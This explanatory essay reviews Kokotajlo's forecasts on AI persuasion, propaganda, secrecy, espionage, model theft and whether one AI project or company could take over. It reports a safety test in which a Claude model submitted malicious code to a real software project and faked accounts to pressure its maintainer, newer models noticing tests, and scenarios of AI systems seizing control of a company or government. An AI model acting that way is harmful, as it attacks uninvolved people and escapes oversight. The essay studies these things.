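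A newer study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people do as well as what they think. In it, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about either a real petition or something neutral. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Supplying information was among the best ways to increase support for the petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The strategies that changed minds most were not generally the ones that produced the most signatures, but the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation because they had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other.

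The people who changed their opinions were mainly those who hadn't supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A test of whether AI changes people's minds would therefore miss the use Kokotajlo predicted, in which ideological groups apply persuasion tools to their own members. Signing a petition is a small commitment, though, compared with the loyalty he had in mind.

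### From the laboratory to real campaigns

In all these experiments, people agreed to talk to an AI system about politics, often for payment. A campaign would first have to get their attention. If 5% of voters talked to a campaign's chatbot and each moved by 3 points on a scale of support, the average across the electorate would move by 0.15 points. Fewer than 0.15% of votes would probably change, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 will usually vote the same way as before. Real voters also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai point out. A small average shift could still decide a close election, but these experiments are weak evidence that chatbots can transform a country's politics.

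Warnings may reduce the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Such warnings could help protect people from propaganda, but here the chatbot was arguing truthfully for the view that most economists hold, so warnings can also make people reject a correct argument.

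The experiments test only chatbots, one of Kokotajlo's six kinds of tool, and he thought feeders and analysers were more worrying. He told Collier that a company trying to influence its users would tilt its system too slightly for outsiders to notice. To train the system to do this, the company would need to measure whether people's opinions were changing, which he considered a substantial technical problem. He didn't think companies were doing this, and noted that no whistleblower had reported it.

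### The propaganda forecast for 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is more dramatic than his 2020 post. In it, by 2024, political campaigns train models to produce content that moves opinion in polls, Russia uses AI to produce far more propaganda, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and conform to its opinions without noticing, and many Western governments are gridlocked.

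*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were completely correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The reviewer did not score propaganda separately, but had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. In his 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had grown less than he feared. He had expected left-leaning technology companies to use AI to moderate discussion more heavily, and their opponents to build a separate internet in response. Instead, many companies became more neutral or moved towards Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, which still has plenty of left-wing users.

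Kokotajlo was less sure how much influence AI has had in total. It might be negligible, or as large as he predicted but unnoticed, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That uncertainty is reasonable, but the split internet would have been easy to see and didn't happen, so the more cautious 2020 post has held up better than the scenario.

### Prediction tools

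Some entries describe changes that could help a society respond to AI. Entry 9 is about tools that are dramatically better at predicting things like elections, wars and technological progress. Kokotajlo thought they could prevent mistakes and needless conflicts, or cause instability if only a few groups had them. They might also help people predict AGI, which would help safety work but could attract investors and make AGI arrive sooner.

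AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, ranked them ahead of the public but behind the best professionals. Wilson (2026) then reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which people can also enter.

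Matching professional forecasters falls short of the dramatic improvement in entry 9, though AI systems could make good forecasts available on far more questions. These systems also haven't made AI progress easy to predict. The AI Futures Project, for example, recently forecast the research speed-up wrongly.

### Public attention and warning shots

Entry 24 covers changes in how much attention AGI gets. Greater attention could lead to more safety work, but also to panic, a movement for AI rights, or disillusionment if AGI then fails to arrive. AI had become a prominent issue by the US elections of November 2026. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Most of these are not the dangers that concerned Kokotajlo.

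Attention to one danger can still help with another if it leads to laws that cover both. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in Transformer, judged that AI seemed to decide few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and strong legislation became much more likely, although it has not yet become law and would still need President Trump's signature.

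Entry 27 is about evidence that convinces at least an important minority that AGI is near. Kokotajlo expected this to bring more people into safety work and to help those already there focus on the situation they actually face. The forecasters who moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic fit this description. They show that evidence can change the beliefs of people who were already paying attention, which is easier than bringing new people into safety work.

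A warning shot (entry 28) could motivate people and teach them how AI systems fail. *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast none for 2024, because the AI systems in its scenario made obvious mistakes instead of deceiving people cleverly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

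*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

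The response has been real but narrow. Anthropic published its own assessment in October, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The same month, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These steps reduce the chance of another accident during testing. A warning shot has to be small for people to learn from it safely, which also makes it easier to dismiss. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can point out that the July test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off and that nobody was hurt.

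## Secrecy, espionage and how far one AI project can get ahead

The public knows about the July test because the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both published accounts of it. AI projects can also keep what they learn secret, and four entries on the list affect how long secrecy would keep them ahead of rivals.

Entry 37 is a major leak, similar to Edward Snowden's release of documents from the US National Security Agency. If much AI progress is secret, such a leak could make advanced AI arrive sooner and leave more groups competing to build it. Entry 38 is a shift in favour of espionage, perhaps because quantum computers break current encryption or because software becomes better at finding security flaws than at defending against attacks. Kokotajlo thought this might prevent any project from staying ahead for long. Entry 39 is a shift against espionage, which in his generated future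 helped one company keep its four-month lead.

A single leak does less lasting damage than a spy. If a project is a year ahead and someone publishes everything it knows, the lead disappears, but the project can start building a new one. A spy who passes on every result after two months limits the lead to about two months for as long as the spying continues.

Entry 4 is about the concentration of chip manufacturing in a few places. One country, or a few working together, could restrict AI research by controlling the supply of chips. A rival that steals a project's methods may still be unable to use them, because it also needs chips, which it can't copy over a network.

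### The 2019 argument

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one AI project could get far ahead even if AI develops gradually. Many people who expect gradual development think otherwise, because innovations spread through trade and theft and rivals can unite against a leader. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a chance of 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world.

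Kokotajlo began with countries, claiming that several times in the last 300 years one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of about 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over. If progress is ten times faster, the equivalent lead is three years, and at 100 times faster it is just under four months.

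One reader doubted the historical argument, saying that a country moved back in time would lose the trade that supplies its army, and that the United States failed politically in Afghanistan despite far better technology. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project either publishes a discovery, so that everyone can use it, or hoards it. As an invented example, suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, the leading project hoards 100 and its closest rival hoards 90. The leader makes less than a tenth of all discoveries, but it gains 1,100 usable ideas a year compared with the rival's 1,090, so its lead grows by ten ideas a year. The lead grows faster if having more ideas helps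 a project find new ones.

Hoarding ideas gives a project an advantage only if the ideas stay secret. Kokotajlo expected successful spying and leaks to increase only slightly, because the projects would still consist of people working in companies and governments. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. He also doubted that companies would have to sell their discoveries quickly. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for example, was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

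In the future he described, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on. They receive huge investments, or governments nationalise them, and they keep using public research while hiding their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. For six months to match his 30-year threshold, progress would have to be 60 times faster.

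Rivals might respond by sharing research among themselves and keeping it from the leader. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive advantage. This second reply makes the conclusion less alarming, since one person would find it harder to misuse a coalition of most of the world's AI companies than a single company. However, Kokotajlo thought only a few people would control even a broad coalition.

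Christiano gave more weight to computing power, energy and data than to rare individuals. He also argued that a company selling its technology can reinvest the revenue and outgrow one that keeps its technology to itself. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing a booming economy to pay for a secret project.

### The 2021 correction

In January 2021 Kokotajlo retracted a key step. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas only the leader has and the time a rival needs to catch up. When everyone speeds up, a rival needs less time to close a lead of the same number of ideas.

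Suppose a project is three years ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year, so its lead is 300 ideas. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a rival can match those 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

How far one AI project can get ahead depends on how much of its progress is its own. Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

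In the example above, suppose 900 of the 1,000 ideas are public, the leader finds the other 100, and the rival finds 50 of its own. After three years the leader is 450 ideas ahead, which the rival could make up in less than six months.

A commenter asked whether a project's ability to take over would depend on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". Under his assumptions, the two measures give the same answer. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at 1,000 a year. A project that starts 300 ideas ahead therefore has to increase its lead tenfold. But real ideas differ in importance, so one breakthrough could matter more than thousands of small improvements.

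Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in a soft takeoff, and that technology projects fairly often have such a lead. But he gave up the argument that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping it. He told a commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion when many projects contribute to progress, though he thought a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning would probably still be enough. He also expected spying to speed up less than research, which would help a leader, but he didn't know whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed.

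Automated research could make a lead easier to keep. If a company's best researchers are AI systems that nobody else can use, they speed up its work without speeding up its rivals'. Accelerating growth can also make a constant lead in time more valuable. If two economies double every year, one that is a year ahead is twice as large as the other. If both double every three months, the one that is a year ahead is 16 times as large. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought explores how a leading country could come to dominate world output in this way without fighting a war.

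### Could a company take over a country?

To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major nation could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano didn't think a company could do it. Size is one reason to distinguish companies from nations. Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world's resources. A commenter noted that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year made up only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it.

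Kokotajlo answered in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. This would usually happen after the company's own AI systems had taken control of the company. In August 2026, he similarly told Lawfare that a chief executive with an army of perfectly obedient superintelligent AIs might be able to use the government as a puppet.

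This answers the objection about size, but the history of warships doesn't show how much better at politics a company would have to be. Governments can also defend themselves. When Christiano suggested that a sufficiently productive company could take over by selling products, Kokotajlo replied that it would eventually attract attention and that someone would nationalise, tax or copy it. A company trying to control a government would have to avoid that too.

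### How far ahead are the leaders?

The gaps between public models are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed leaders, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the gap on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January.

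The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A lead of three or four months would be enough for a takeover only at about the fastest pace Kokotajlo considered, 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution. But a lead that shrinks in time can still grow in ability. If research has become twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's work on well-defined tasks, a five-month lead now equals ten months of progress at the old pace, which is more than an earlier lead of eight months.

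Leading companies' public models also differ in test scores. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. That gap overstates how far behind Meta is, because Meta has a stronger version. The index also doesn't show how many months it would take to close the gap.

The leading companies may also have better models than the ones they release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If an open-weight model is three months behind a company's public model, and the public model is six months behind the company's best internal one, the real gap is nine months. The gap is smaller if the open-weight developer also has a better unreleased model.

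Some staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this would look much like those that "go quiet" in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, although the staff are considering it because they worry about safety. Competitors would also lose a way to catch up, because they couldn't collect the models' answers.

### Copying, theft and encryption

Developers can copy some of a better model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, without stealing any files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Copying may partly explain why Moonshot's Kimi models are so close to the leaders.

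A rival that stole a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would have the whole system. In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that such a theft was "quite plausible".

The publicly known cases are smaller. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. TechSpot reported in October that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

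Also in October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code. Protecting weights and code isn't enough to protect a lead, because messages and recorded meetings can contain valuable research ideas. None of these cases shows that a rival obtained a leading model, but a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

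AI is also making some attacks cheaper, as entry 38 anticipated. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an AI model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AI can also help defenders find flaws, but they still have to get fixes to users before attackers exploit those flaws.

Kokotajlo expected the threat to encryption to come from quantum computers, but AI systems found weaknesses by doing mathematics. In a joint statement in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both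 plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027. Entry 39 of Kokotajlo's list includes this type of encryption as a defence against quantum computers, and it is now also a defence against AI.

When two companies separately make the same kind of discovery, that is evidence against either having a long lead. A secret idea gives much less of an advantage once a rival finds it too. If the 93-day gap that Raschka measured also applied to finding weaknesses like these, an open-weight model could find similar ones by about March 2027, possibly before both companies had changed their encryption. The real delay is probably longer, because the models that found the original weaknesses were unreleased.

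### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo now wants to prevent any project from getting far ahead. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the US and China agree to ban runaway automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. In July 2026 he explained its approach to secrecy in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations private and the weights secret.

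Outside researchers could then check safety claims and look for hidden loyalties that a company might have trained into its models. Companies would also have less reason to rush to make a discovery their rivals would see immediately. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to catch up, which would make it harder for a few executives or one president to control all the most powerful AI.

Algorithms may be hard to keep secret, since researchers can memorise many of them. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would reach outsiders under full openness. It puts the figure at 47% if auditors decided what could leave the data centres, and at 14% even if researchers had to live on site without communicating with anyone outside.

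If the methods are public, a secret project's main disadvantage is a shortage of chips. Concentrated manufacturing (entry 4) makes chips easier to track, because Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, have records of their customers. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that governments could use such records and other methods to locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remainder would know almost as much as everyone else but have far less computing power. One critic of the plan fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres would no longer be enough.

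The supply of chips would also keep growing during the slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the agreement collapsed, countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. A project could then turn a small lead into a large one more quickly. The plan would therefore put data centres built after the agreement where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. The US might build its new ones in Mongolia, and China in Canada.

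The plan would require the US to let China see valuable secret research that currently keeps American companies ahead. The AI Futures Project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.
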